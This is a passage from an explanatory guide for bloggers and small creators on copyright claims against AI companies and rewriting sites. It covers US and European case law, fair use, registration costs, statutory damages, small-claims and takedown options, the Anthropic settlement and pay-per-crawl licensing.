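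An AI company can therefore say that its answers take only the parts of a page that anyone may copy. This argument is strongest for recipes. In *Publications International v. Meredith* (1996), a US appeal court refused to stop a publisher from copying the ingredients and directions of a rival's yogurt recipes, but left open the possibility that copyright protects recipes with more of the writer's own commentary. Other kinds of pages contain more material that a creator can claim as protected.

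| Page | What anyone may reuse | What copyright usually protects |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas cake recipe | Ingredients, quantities, oven temperature, the steps | The introduction, advice in the blogger's own words, photographs |
| Air purifier test | Measurements, prices, the test method | The written verdict, photographs, perhaps scores based on judgement |
| Guide to an island | Ferry times, addresses, opening hours | Descriptions, an original selection of places |
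| Essay about a parent's illness | The events | Nearly all the wording, and how the writer tells the story |

The creator can reply that a crawler copies the whole page, including the introduction. Almost every page that a person wrote contains something protected by copyright, so it is usually easy to show that the copy on the company's server includes protected material. This is much harder to show for an AI answer that repeats only a recipe's oven temperature.

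Creators who have AI write their pages may have no copyright to enforce. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works made purely by AI, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position in March 2026, according to Mills's *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (2026).

Short, factual text can qualify for copyright protection. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence for using summaries, called headnotes, from its Westlaw database to train a search engine for lawyers. Each headnote states one legal point from a court's opinion, in 800 characters or fewer if possible. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the 2,243 headnotes in dispute. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes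 "possess a creative spark", even though they summarise opinions that anyone may copy. A blogger who explains why fruit cakes crack makes similar choices about what matters and how to word it.

In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to written works, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. It would therefore not protect "Bake for three hours at 150°C", whether or not the doctrine applies to the headnotes.

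Copyright protects product tests less than the work behind them might suggest. If a reviewer spends a week timing how fast air purifiers clear smoke from a room, the times are facts, and an AI system can repeat them. A score that reflects the reviewer's judgement is more likely to be protected. In 1994 a US appeal court held that copyright protected a guide's estimates of used-car values because they reflected judgement.

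Copyright law therefore gives less protection to the kinds of pages that are more likely to lose visits. In the AOP's figures, search visits to how-to articles fell by more than a fifth in one quarter, while visits to opinion pieces rose. How-to articles consist largely of methods, which copyright doesn't protect. Personal essays have the fullest protection, but they are the least likely to be replaced by a summary.

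### Copies made for training and grounding

Before training a model, a company collects and stores full copies of pages. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that OpenAI and Microsoft argue models "learn" from works rather than reproduce them. That may be true of the finished model, but the stored pages are still copies. The argument is stronger as part of a fair-use defence than as a denial of copying.

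A harder problem for a small creator is showing that the company used their particular page. In April 2025, the courts combined about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In that case, OpenAI says it took data from Common Crawl and used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If OpenAI filters what it downloads, finding a blog in Common Crawl doesn't prove that the blog was in the training data. The creator might have to sue to see the company's records.

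Grounding also copies pages, but the AI company may argue it had permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a US court found that a writer had given Google an implied licence to show stored copies of his pages, because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. An AI company could make the same argument about a blogger whose robots.txt file allows its search crawler.

The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft deny that any such licence exists, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Creators have a good argument for older pages, because a blogger who allowed Googlebot in 2015 agreed to a listing in search results and could not have agreed to AI Overviews, which didn't exist. The argument is weaker now that Google offers a setting to keep pages out of its AI answers. A blogger who knows about the setting and doesn't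 use it looks more like the writer in *Field*, even if the blogger's only reason is to avoid losing visits.

### When an answer is too close to the page

An AI answer can infringe without repeating whole sentences. US courts ask whether it is "substantially similar" to the protected parts of the original, which leaves a lot of room for argument about summaries.

The most useful ruling so far for creators concerns Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose model, Command, can answer questions from retrieved articles. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that 14 publishers, including The Guardian, Condé Nast and Forbes, sued the company. They objected partly to "substitutive summaries", which they said took the place of their articles. Cohere replied that Command "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (ChatGPT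 Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025).

In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim that Cohere's AI summaries infringe copyright. Some of the examples allegedly lifted phrases and followed an article's organisation and style, rather than taking only its facts. The ruling establishes that an AI summary can infringe, but the court has not yet decided whether Cohere's summaries did. Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025) describes the result as leaving a factual issue for later.

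Judge Stein has treated ChatGPT's summaries of news articles and novels differently. In April 2025 he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over short bullet-point versions of its articles. In October 2025 he let novelists pursue a claim over outputs that included a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a reader could find that it reproduced the book's plot, characters and tone. The two decisions are consistent because a novelist, unlike a reporter, invents the events. Most bloggers' work is closer to reporting than to fiction.

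If an answer engine responds to a question about the Christmas cake with a baking time and a temperature, it has copied nothing that copyright protects. If it lists the blogger's steps in its own words, it has probably still copied only the method, which copyright doesn't protect either. If it also retells the story of the grandmother who burned the cake in 1974, in the same order and with the same joke, the blogger has a real argument for infringement. But an answer engine has little reason to retell that story to someone who asked about baking times.

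Answers that blend several sources are even harder to challenge. A "Frankenstein recipe" may take a line or two from each of eight blogs, so each blogger can claim only a small part of it as their own.

OpenAI also says word-for-word copying is rare. Its expert found 24 instances in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 833,000, PayAuthors reports. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, though OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. The figure also excludes close paraphrase, which is the issue in the dispute over Cohere's summaries.

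The parties also disagree about who makes the copy. In a case over song lyrics, Anthropic argues that users cause its model Claude to produce any lyrics that appear in its output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). That argument is plausible when a user asks for the full words of a song. It would be a weak defence for Google's AI Overviews, since someone who searches for "Christmas cake baking time" hasn't asked Google to copy anyone's page.

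Creators have a more straightforward claim against a rewriting site, because its operator worked from one identifiable page and published the result, often with the page's photographs. Cropping or recolouring a photo doesn't make it free to use. A judge can also decide such a case without ruling on AI training.

### The four fair-use factors

Fair use is a defence, so the company has to prove it. A judge weighs four factors together. *Ross* is a good example because it is the first US appeal ruling on AI training. The details below come mainly from Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

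The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and less likely if it is commercial. The court found ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same thing. ROSS said its users never saw a headnote, only passages from public court opinions, but the court looked at what the training was for.

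The second factor is the nature of the original work. Copying factual, published work is easier to justify than copying fiction or private papers. This counted slightly in ROSS's favour, and it would also weaken most bloggers' claims.

The third factor is how much the company took. ROSS said it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. By that reasoning, a company that copies one recipe can't excuse the copying on the grounds that it didn't copy a thousand others.

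The last factor is how the copying affects the original's market or value. ROSS had advertised its product as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms switched, so this factor also went against ROSS.

ROSS compared itself to Google Books, which scanned whole libraries so that people could search them. The court answered that Google's tool could lead readers to buy a book, whereas ROSS aimed to replace Westlaw. An answer engine falls between the two. It links to its sources, but Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site. The court also wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", and ROSS could have written its own training questions from millions of free court opinions.

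This is encouraging for creators, but the case differs greatly from those about generative AI. ROSS's software only retrieved existing text and never wrote anything. The judges stressed this, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost at once. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where the cases against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are. The Third Circuit also doesn't always side with the copyright owner. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) describes an April decision for a website that posts technical standards that governments have written into law. The court thought the posting was probably fair use, partly because it was likely to have a limited effect on the owner's market.

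### Lost sales, lost fees and dilution

Judges disagree most about market harm. Copyright owners have argued that AI companies harm them by replacing sales of the original, depriving them of licence fees, and filling the market with new, competing text, which lawyers call dilution.

Two California judges considered these arguments within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on theirs. The table compares the two rulings with *Ross*.

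| | Lost sales | Lost licence fees | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | The authors didn't claim that Claude gave users copies of their books | Rejected: the law doesn't reserve this market for authors | Rejected: like complaining that schools teach children to write |
| *Kadrey* | Llama could not reproduce any significant part of the books | Rejected as circular | Accepted in principle, but the authors had almost no evidence |
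| *Ross* | Accepted: ROSS was building a substitute | Accepted: harm to potential markets | Not tested, since ROSS's software wrote nothing |

Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz* that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic then settled, so no appeals court will review his reasoning in that case. The piracy ruling does little to help creators who publish free pages, because anyone could lawfully open them. It might help a creator whose work was copied from behind a paywall into a training set.

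Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was concerned about dilution, and thought a flood of AI-written biographies might barely affect a famous biography but would hurt lesser-known books on the same person. An independent creator is much more like the lesser-known biographer. Both judges ruled on the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, so a plaintiff with better evidence could get a different result.

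The objection to dilution is that copyright has never protected anyone from having more competitors. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted in the OpenAI cases, Sag (2026), a law professor, calls these harms speculative and collective, and thinks a law of individual rights is a poor fit for them. He accepts that some indirect forms of substitution may count. But in Chhabria's reading, the statute concerns the effect on the market for the work and doesn't require the competing text to resemble it.

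Even if Chhabria is right, a food blogger would struggle to prove dilution. Decrypt Ads found about 2,100 domains that appear to publish AI-generated recipes, which is good evidence that such recipes are flooding the market. But the blogger would have to connect those recipes to the company they are suing. The company could then argue that a model trained only on old cookbooks and licensed text would have produced much the same flood.

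Treating unpaid licence fees as a reason that training is not fair use is circular, as Chhabria recognised, because the company owes no fee if training is fair use. Courts in New York can partly avoid this problem. Under a 1994 appeal ruling there, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, lost fees count if the licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. In its brief in the OpenAI cases, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says that "robust" licensing markets for AI training exist. Sag replies that licences which grant access or avoid lawsuits don't establish a broader market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. His last point is strongest for small sites, since a company can negotiate with fifty newspaper groups but not with every blogger.

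### Whether lost visits count as market harm

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is better evidence of substitution than the plaintiffs had in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. It supports a claim over grounding more than a claim over training, because it measured the effect of AI Overviews.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if the defendant's kind of copying became widespread. A court can therefore look at what Overviews do to websites in general. This largely answers an objection Google could raise, that leaving one blog out of an Overview would not have saved that blog any visits.

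The Google Books ruling, which Judge Stein has to follow, is a more serious difficulty. In 2015 a New York appeal court accepted that some people would find what they needed in one of Google's short extracts and never buy the book, such as a student who wants to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The court held that such a lost sale generally doesn't count as harm, because the student took only a fact. Someone who reads a baking time in an Overview and closes the page has also taken only a fact.

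A creator would therefore need to show that readers stayed away because the answer gave them protected expression. For the site that loses 13,930 visits and $348 a month to Overviews, only about $35 a month would count if one in ten of those lost visits involved an answer that closely followed the creator's own writing. The real share is unknown because none of the studies of lost visits measured how closely the answers followed the pages, but it is probably lower for recipes than for reviews.

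### The cases waiting for a ruling

The next big decision will probably come from Judge Stein. Hendrix reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Its title indicates that the US government is among those backing fair use.

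Creators should watch whether the judge treats grounding separately from training. OpenAI says the publishers confuse training with ChatGPT's web browsing, which it calls a separate feature. The publishers' own motion covers only training, but in opposing the companies' motions they argue that grounding isn't fair use either. Creators could lose on training and still win on grounding, which does more than training to replace visits to their sites.

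In California, music publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's answers. At one hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her view of mash-ups would also be relevant to Frankenstein recipes. A separate claim over more than 20,000 songs failed in November, though Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend it and try again.

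### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no general fair-use defence. A company has to fit its copying into a specific exception, such as the one for text and data mining, which creators can opt out of.

The EU's highest court is considering generative AI for the first time in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, says that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced and summarised substantial parts of its articles without permission, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. The court heard the case on 10 March 2026, says Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google. On 3 November an Advocate General, who advises the court's judges, concluded that chatbots' real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications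 in AI chatbot outputs*. The judges, who often follow such opinions but don't have to, had not yet ruled. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, has urged them to be cautious because the facts of the case are unclear.

A win for Like Company might not help every blogger. Part of its claim rests on a right that a 2019 EU directive gave press publishers, which doesn't cover blogs that operate outside the editorial control of a news publisher or similar service. Bloggers still have ordinary copyright. The EU court has held that copyright can protect even an eleven-word extract if it expresses the author's own creative choices, but it wouldn't protect a fact such as a baking time.

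National courts disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts, so the court held that the model contained copies of them. It also held that the text and data mining exception didn't cover those copies. The judgment was open to appeal. It helps creators only if a model has memorised their text, and models rarely memorise a page that appears on only one blog.

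A week earlier, the High Court in London reached the opposite view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. During the trial, the photo agency dropped its claim over training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained its image generator in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point, but the court later allowed it to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

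The British government proposed an opt-out exception in 2024, but in March 2026 it reported that it no longer had a preferred option, so commercial training in the UK still requires permission. As Getty found, that requirement is little use against a company that trains its models abroad.

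## What one creator can claim and collect

A creator with a good copyright claim can still lose money by pursuing it. In the United States, the amount a court can award depends heavily on whether the creator registered the work with the Copyright Office before someone copied it. The Authors Guild (2026) warned in comments to the Office that individual creators are far more likely than companies to skip registration when fees rise.

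### Registration and damages in the United States

A blogger owns the copyright in a post as soon as they write it, without any paperwork. But the owner of an American work can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that applying isn't enough. The Office currently charges an extra $800 for a faster decision.

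Any owner who wins can recover actual damages, meaning the income they lost, plus any further profit the copier made from the work. The owner has to produce evidence of both, which is hard for a blogger whose traffic was already falling.

A creator can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. The court chooses a sum between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the copier infringed wilfully. It can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. For a published post, a creator can get statutory damages or legal fees only if they registered the post before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it.

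If a company copied a post in 2023 and the blogger registers it in 2026, the blogger still can't get statutory damages for the 2023 copy. US courts usually treat later copying of the same kind by the same company as a continuation of the first infringement, so registering now mainly helps against anyone who hasn't copied the post yet.

### What it costs to register a blog

The current fees come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fees*, and the planned ones come from its *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026), which it sent to Congress in July.

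| Online application | Fee until 5 January 2027 | Fee proposed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One work by one author who owns it | $45 | $55 |
| Standard application | $65 | $85 |
| Group of short online texts | $65 | $130 |
| Group of published photographs | $55 | $85 |
| Group of updates to a news website | $95 | $275 |

The Office published its final rule on 18 November 2026 (Authors Guild, *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027*, 2026). It reduced certain increases, according to the headline of Brachmann's *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 20* (2026), so some final fees may be lower than the July figures.

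For most bloggers, group registration for short online texts is the best value. It covers 2 to 50 texts, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 67* requires each to be 50 to 17,500 words long. The other main conditions, according to JD Supra, are that the same person or people wrote every text, are named as its owners, and published all of the texts online within three calendar months. A post by a hired writer therefore needs a separate application. The registration doesn't cover photographs, as Quarles' *Protect Your Posts* points out, so a food blogger needs a second one for the pictures.

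Only sites that mainly report current events can use the news-website option, under a definition the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) adopted in August. A site about one town might qualify, but a recipe blog wouldn't.

### Three hundred copied posts

Suppose a blogger has published five posts a month for five years, or 300 posts. Each three-month group contains only 15 posts, so the blogger needs 20 applications, which cost $1,300 at the current fee and $2,600 at the July figure. Registering the posts one at a time would cost $13,500. Someone who had published 300 posts in a year and a half, at 50 a quarter, would need only six applications and pay $390 at the current fee.

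Now suppose an American rewriting site copies all 300 posts closely enough to infringe, and takes 10,000 visits a month from the blog for a year. At $25 per thousand visits, the blogger loses $3,000.

| | Blogger registered before the copying | Blogger registered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court | At least $225,000 (300 × $750), and possibly lawyers' fees | $3,000, plus any further profit the copier made |
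| Copyright Claims Board | Up to $30,000 | Up to $15,000 in statutory damages |

The $225,000 depends on the court treating each post as a separate work. US law allows only one statutory award for a compilation, and the copier could argue that the blog is a compilation. The blogger has a good counterargument because they published the posts separately and the Copyright Office registers each post in a group as a separate work. IPWatchdog (2020) says the owner may seek a separate award for each post.

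A federal suit that goes through an appeal costs $278,000, according to an often-quoted figure from a 2017 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association. Most cases settle long before an appeal, but a blogger who can recover only $3,000 would spend more than that on a lawyer's first few weeks. Even the blogger who registered in time could spend more than the minimum award, unless the judge orders the copier to pay the blogger's legal fees.

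Early registration helps mostly before trial, because a copier who faces at least $225,000 has a reason to settle and a lawyer may take the case for a share of any money recovered. It helps little if the copier has no assets or can't be found.

Against an AI company, the same blogger would also have to defeat the fair-use defence.

### The Copyright Claims Board

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the U.S. Copyright Office, opened in 2022. It holds hearings online and awards up to $30,000 per case. According to the Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026), a claimant pays $40 to file and another $60 if the case goes ahead, and two-thirds of claimants represent themselves.

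The Board can award statutory damages of up to $15,000 per work, according to *Wallace Feng Discusses Recent Statistics from the U.S. Copyright Claims Board* (Feng, 2026). The blogger who registered in time could reach the $30,000 cap with two posts. The law that created the Board also lets it award statutory damages for works registered too late to get them in federal court, but only up to $7,500 per work and $15,000 in total. For the blogger in the example who registered late, that is up to five times the provable loss. That blogger could choose two clearly copied posts from the same quarter, register them together for $65 and pay the Board $100.

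The Board has serious limits, however. The accused has 60 days to opt out, which ends the case there and leaves the creator to sue in federal court. The Office puts the opt-out rate at roughly a third. An AI company facing a dispute over training could opt out. The Board also can't order anyone to stop copying, and it can't hear a claim against anyone outside the United States, so it couldn't hear one against the Bulgarian site that remixed FamilyVacationist's articles.

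Few claims have ended in a decision. The Copyright Claims Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs April 2026* (2026) counts 1,920 claims up to March 2026, with these outcomes among them:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Dismissed after the Board's first check of the claim | 787 |
| Dismissed because the claimant filed no valid proof of delivering the papers | 272 |
| Ended by an opt-out | 168 |
| Withdrawn, with or without a settlement | 154 |
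| Known settlements | 155 |
| Decided after both sides took part | 25 |
| Decided after the accused stopped responding | 22 |

The largest group, 41% of all claims, failed at the first check, even though claimants get two chances to correct mistakes. Careful claimants should therefore do better than these totals suggest. The second group, claims that failed because the papers weren't delivered, is more worrying for bloggers. A claimant has to deliver the papers to a real person or company, and many rewriting sites hide their owners behind invented names.

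The Copyright Office says contested decisions have split fairly evenly between claimants and respondents. It also believes the threat of a claim persuades some copiers to settle before anyone files, and those settlements would not appear in the statistics. The Copyright Claims Board is therefore most useful against an identifiable American business that copied a few posts or photographs and would rather settle than contest the claim.

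### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to writers so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge Alsup found that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement comes to about $3,000 per book, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books it covers.

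The money went only to people who owned rights in books on a fixed list. Each listed book had to be in one of two pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded, have an ISBN or an Amazon identifier (ASIN), and have a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The settlement didn't cover website text because Anthropic was paying for copies taken from pirate libraries. Crawlers copy free blog posts directly from the web, and Alsup's ruling on training gave the company little reason to pay for those copies. Most posts would also not have met the registration requirement. A blogger who had turned their recipes into a cookbook could have claimed for the cookbook if it was on the settlement's list, but not for the blog.

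Creators can no longer join the Anthropic copyright settlement. Its website gives 30 March 2026 as the deadline for claims and listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they went out that week, at $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 works. That is about 70% of each award, and the rest will follow once Anthropic has made its last payment into the fund. For traditionally published books, author and publisher split the money equally by default.

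The settlement paid $3,000 per book, four times the minimum statutory award. At that rate, the example blogger's posts would bring in $900,000, but nothing in the settlement suggests that another company would pay as much for free web pages.

### Class actions that could include website owners

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This would suit bloggers, since the other members of the class pay nothing up front and share in any settlement. But the court has to approve the class first, and a class of book authors is easier to define. A book has an ISBN, a known publisher and often a copyright registration, while a blog may contain guest posts, agency photographs and comments that belong to dozens of people.

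Online creators have begun to bring such cases. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) counts at least six new AI copyright suits that month, mostly by YouTubers and other online creators. One is a proposed class action against Meta by YouTubers and podcasters. A travel blogger who also posts videos might fall within a class like that, but only for the videos.

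A California case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, came closer to including bloggers. It began partly with a 2023 complaint on behalf of people whose online writing and pictures Google had collected for its AI. Book authors and visual artists continued the case as plaintiffs, so a blogger with registered photographs has more reason to follow it than one with only text.

Whether a blogger can collect from a class action depends on how the class is defined, including whether it covers web pages or only books, images or videos, which dates it covers, and whether it requires copyright registration. Once a court approves a class, its members are normally bound by the result unless they opt out by a deadline, even if they never hear about the case. Most blogs would have been left out of a settlement like Anthropic's because their posts weren't registered in time. Registering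 new posts promptly would at least avoid that problem.

### Getting a rewritten copy taken down

Creators often want a copy removed more than they want damages. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, they can send the web host a removal notice for free, even if they haven't registered the work. The law protects hosts from paying damages for their customers' infringements if the hosts remove copies promptly after a proper notice.

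Suppose a rewriting site has published the Christmas cake post along with its photographs. The blogger would go through these steps:

1. Save dated copies of both pages, and note the address of each copied page and image.
2. Find the company that hosts the site, using a free hosting lookup. If the result is Cloudflare, the site's real host is usually hidden behind it, and Cloudflare's complaint form can pass the notice on.
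3. Look up the host's copyright agent in the Copyright Office's public directory.
4. Send the agent a signed notice with contact details, the address of the original and the address of each copy. The notice must state that the blogger believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they own the work or act for its owner.
5. Wait for the host to remove the page and tell its customer, who may send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake.
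6. After a counter-notice, file a lawsuit or a claim with the Copyright Claims Board. Otherwise the host will normally restore the page after 10 to 14 working days.

The blogger can send a similar notice to Google and Bing, which remove the page from their search results. The page stays online, but a rewriting site that depends on search traffic has little reason to keep it. The blogger could use Pinterest's and Etsy's own forms to report the altered pot roast photographs on those sites.

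A blogger can also complain to the site's ad networks. Many sites list the companies that sell their ad space in a public file called ads.txt, at the top level of the domain. The complaint can cite those companies' rules against copied or mass-produced pages, so the blogger doesn't have to prove infringement. This works best with stricter networks such as Raptive, and probably does little with the Russian and Chinese ad companies that Decrypt Ads found behind many AI recipe sites.

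Takedown notices often fail against reworded copies. An employee at the host can quickly see that two paragraphs are identical, but can't quickly decide whether a reworded recipe copies protected writing or only the ingredients and method. If the operator sends a counter-notice, the blogger has to go to court or the Board with a weak claim. A sender who knowingly misrepresents an infringement in a notice can owe damages. By the end of 2025, the Board had received 301 claims over alleged misrepresentations in notices or counter-notices.

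Photographs are the best basis for a takedown notice, even when the blogger minds the copied text more. A cropped or recoloured picture of a cake is still recognisable, and the host may remove the whole page to get rid of it. But the site's operator can put a new version at another address within minutes, and the blogger then has to send another notice.

### When a copier removes the author's name

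Section 1202 of US copyright law, also part of the DMCA, covers "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the title and the copyright notice. It prohibits anyone from removing that information without permission if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide an infringement. It also prohibits adding false information to help or hide an infringement, which a rewriting site might do by putting an invented cook's name on a copied recipe.

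The damages are $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, and most courts don't require registration. For the blogger with 300 unregistered posts, that would be at least $750,000, compared with $3,000 for ordinary infringement. Authors' names and copyright notices may well disappear when AI companies clean up web pages for training.

Courts have been sceptical about these claims against AI companies. In November 2024, Judge McMahon dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because the sites hadn't shown that removing the information from training copies had harmed them. But another judge in the same New York court let The Intercept pursue a similar claim against OpenAI. In April 2025, Judge Stein allowed some newspapers' removal claims against OpenAI but dismissed those against Microsoft.

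Judges also disagree about whether the copy has to be identical to the original. In a case over GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes computer code, a California judge dismissed the programmers' section 1202 claims because the tool's output wasn't identical to their code. The judge then allowed them to appeal that question. Requiring identical copies would rule out most claims over reworded recipes, since the copier can say they wrote a new text and never removed a name from the old one.

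Fair use can also defeat the claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' section 1202 claim because he had found the training to be fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal. An unregistered blogger therefore can't rely on section 1202 to avoid a fair use dispute.

The claim is stronger against someone who crops the blogger's name off a photograph and publishes the picture, because the removal is visible and the copy is nearly identical. But the Copyright Claims Board can't hear it, so the creator would have to pay for a federal suit. The Copyright Office's report to Congress recommends no change to the kinds of claim the Board accepts.

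### What creators outside the United States can use

Most countries don't require creators to register a work before suing over copyright. The United States does, but only for American works, so a British blogger can generally sue there without registering. They still can't get statutory damages or lawyers' fees unless they registered in time. American courts also disagree about whether posting something online publishes it in every country at once. If it does, a British post could count as an American work. Registering a group of posts for $65 avoids that dispute.

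Foreign creators can use the Copyright Claims Board against people in the United States. The board's statistics list 291 claimants from abroad, about 14% of the total. A creator can sue someone in England or Wales for copying through the small-claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, which hears claims for up to £10,000. The loser normally pays little of the winner's legal costs, so a blogger risks much less than in an ordinary suit.

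The European Union's Digital Services Act requires web hosts to let people report illegal content, including infringing copies, and to tell them what the host decided. FamilyVacationist could use this process against the Bulgarian site if an EU company hosts it. The host would still have to judge whether a reworded article infringes.

Some European creators can also get help from a collecting society, which manages rights for many authors and shares out the money it collects. In the Munich case against OpenAI, the society GEMA sued, so no individual songwriter had to hire a lawyer. A society can also bring evidence from many members, while one blogger may be unable to show that a company used their page.

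Writers' collecting societies vary in how well they cover blogs. Germany's VG Wort already pays for online texts that are long enough and attract enough readers. It measures readership with an invisible counter that the author puts on the page, so it has records of who wrote which page and could use them to identify the people it represented in a dispute. Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society mainly pays for books and for articles in magazines and journals, so someone who has published only on a blog may have nothing to claim through it.

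Joining a society doesn't guarantee that it will act against an AI company. It can enforce only the rights its members have given it, and older agreements may not mention AI. A creator should check whether the agreement covers online text and AI use, and whether they can still license their site separately.

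## Selling access to AI companies

Selling access to AI companies spares a creator from having to pay a lawyer and defeat a fair-use defence, as they would if they sued over old copies, but it requires a willing buyer. Several schemes now accept small sites or let them apply, and a few AI companies pay through them. The few amounts made public are tiny for small sites and large for a handful of others.

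### What a creator can sell and how buyers pay

An AI company can buy training rights, which let it train models on a site's pages, or grounding rights, which let it use the pages to write answers. It can also pay for each fetch (one download of a page by a crawler) or for each answer that uses the page. Many deals combine a type of right with one of these payment methods. For example, a company may buy grounding rights and pay per answer.

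Suppose an AI company's crawler fetches the Christmas cake recipe twice in a month, and the company uses it in 1,000 answers. The table compares four ways of pricing that page, using invented prices.

| Pricing | Example terms | Payment for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $1,200 a year for a site of 300 pages | 33 cents |
| Pay per crawl | 1 cent per fetch | 2 cents |
| Pay per use | A tenth of a cent per answer | $1 |
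| Share of revenue | Half of the 1 cent that each answer earns, split equally among eight sources | 63 cents |

With a flat fee, the creator knows the income in advance, however often the company uses the page. Pay per crawl brings in more for pages that a company has to fetch repeatedly, such as ferry timetables, and little for a recipe that never changes. Pay per crawl is also the easiest method to check, because the site's own server records every request. The other two methods depend on how many answers used a page or how much those answers earned. Only the AI company knows these figures, so the creator has to trust its records.

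### How pay per crawl works

A web server sends a numeric code with each reply. Code 200 means that the page follows, and 402 means "payment required", though hardly anyone used 402 until recently. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how the company uses it to sell pages to crawlers:

1. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare, and the crawler signs its requests so that another bot can't run up charges in its name.
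2. The site's owner sets a price and decides whether each crawler gets in free, has to pay or stays out.
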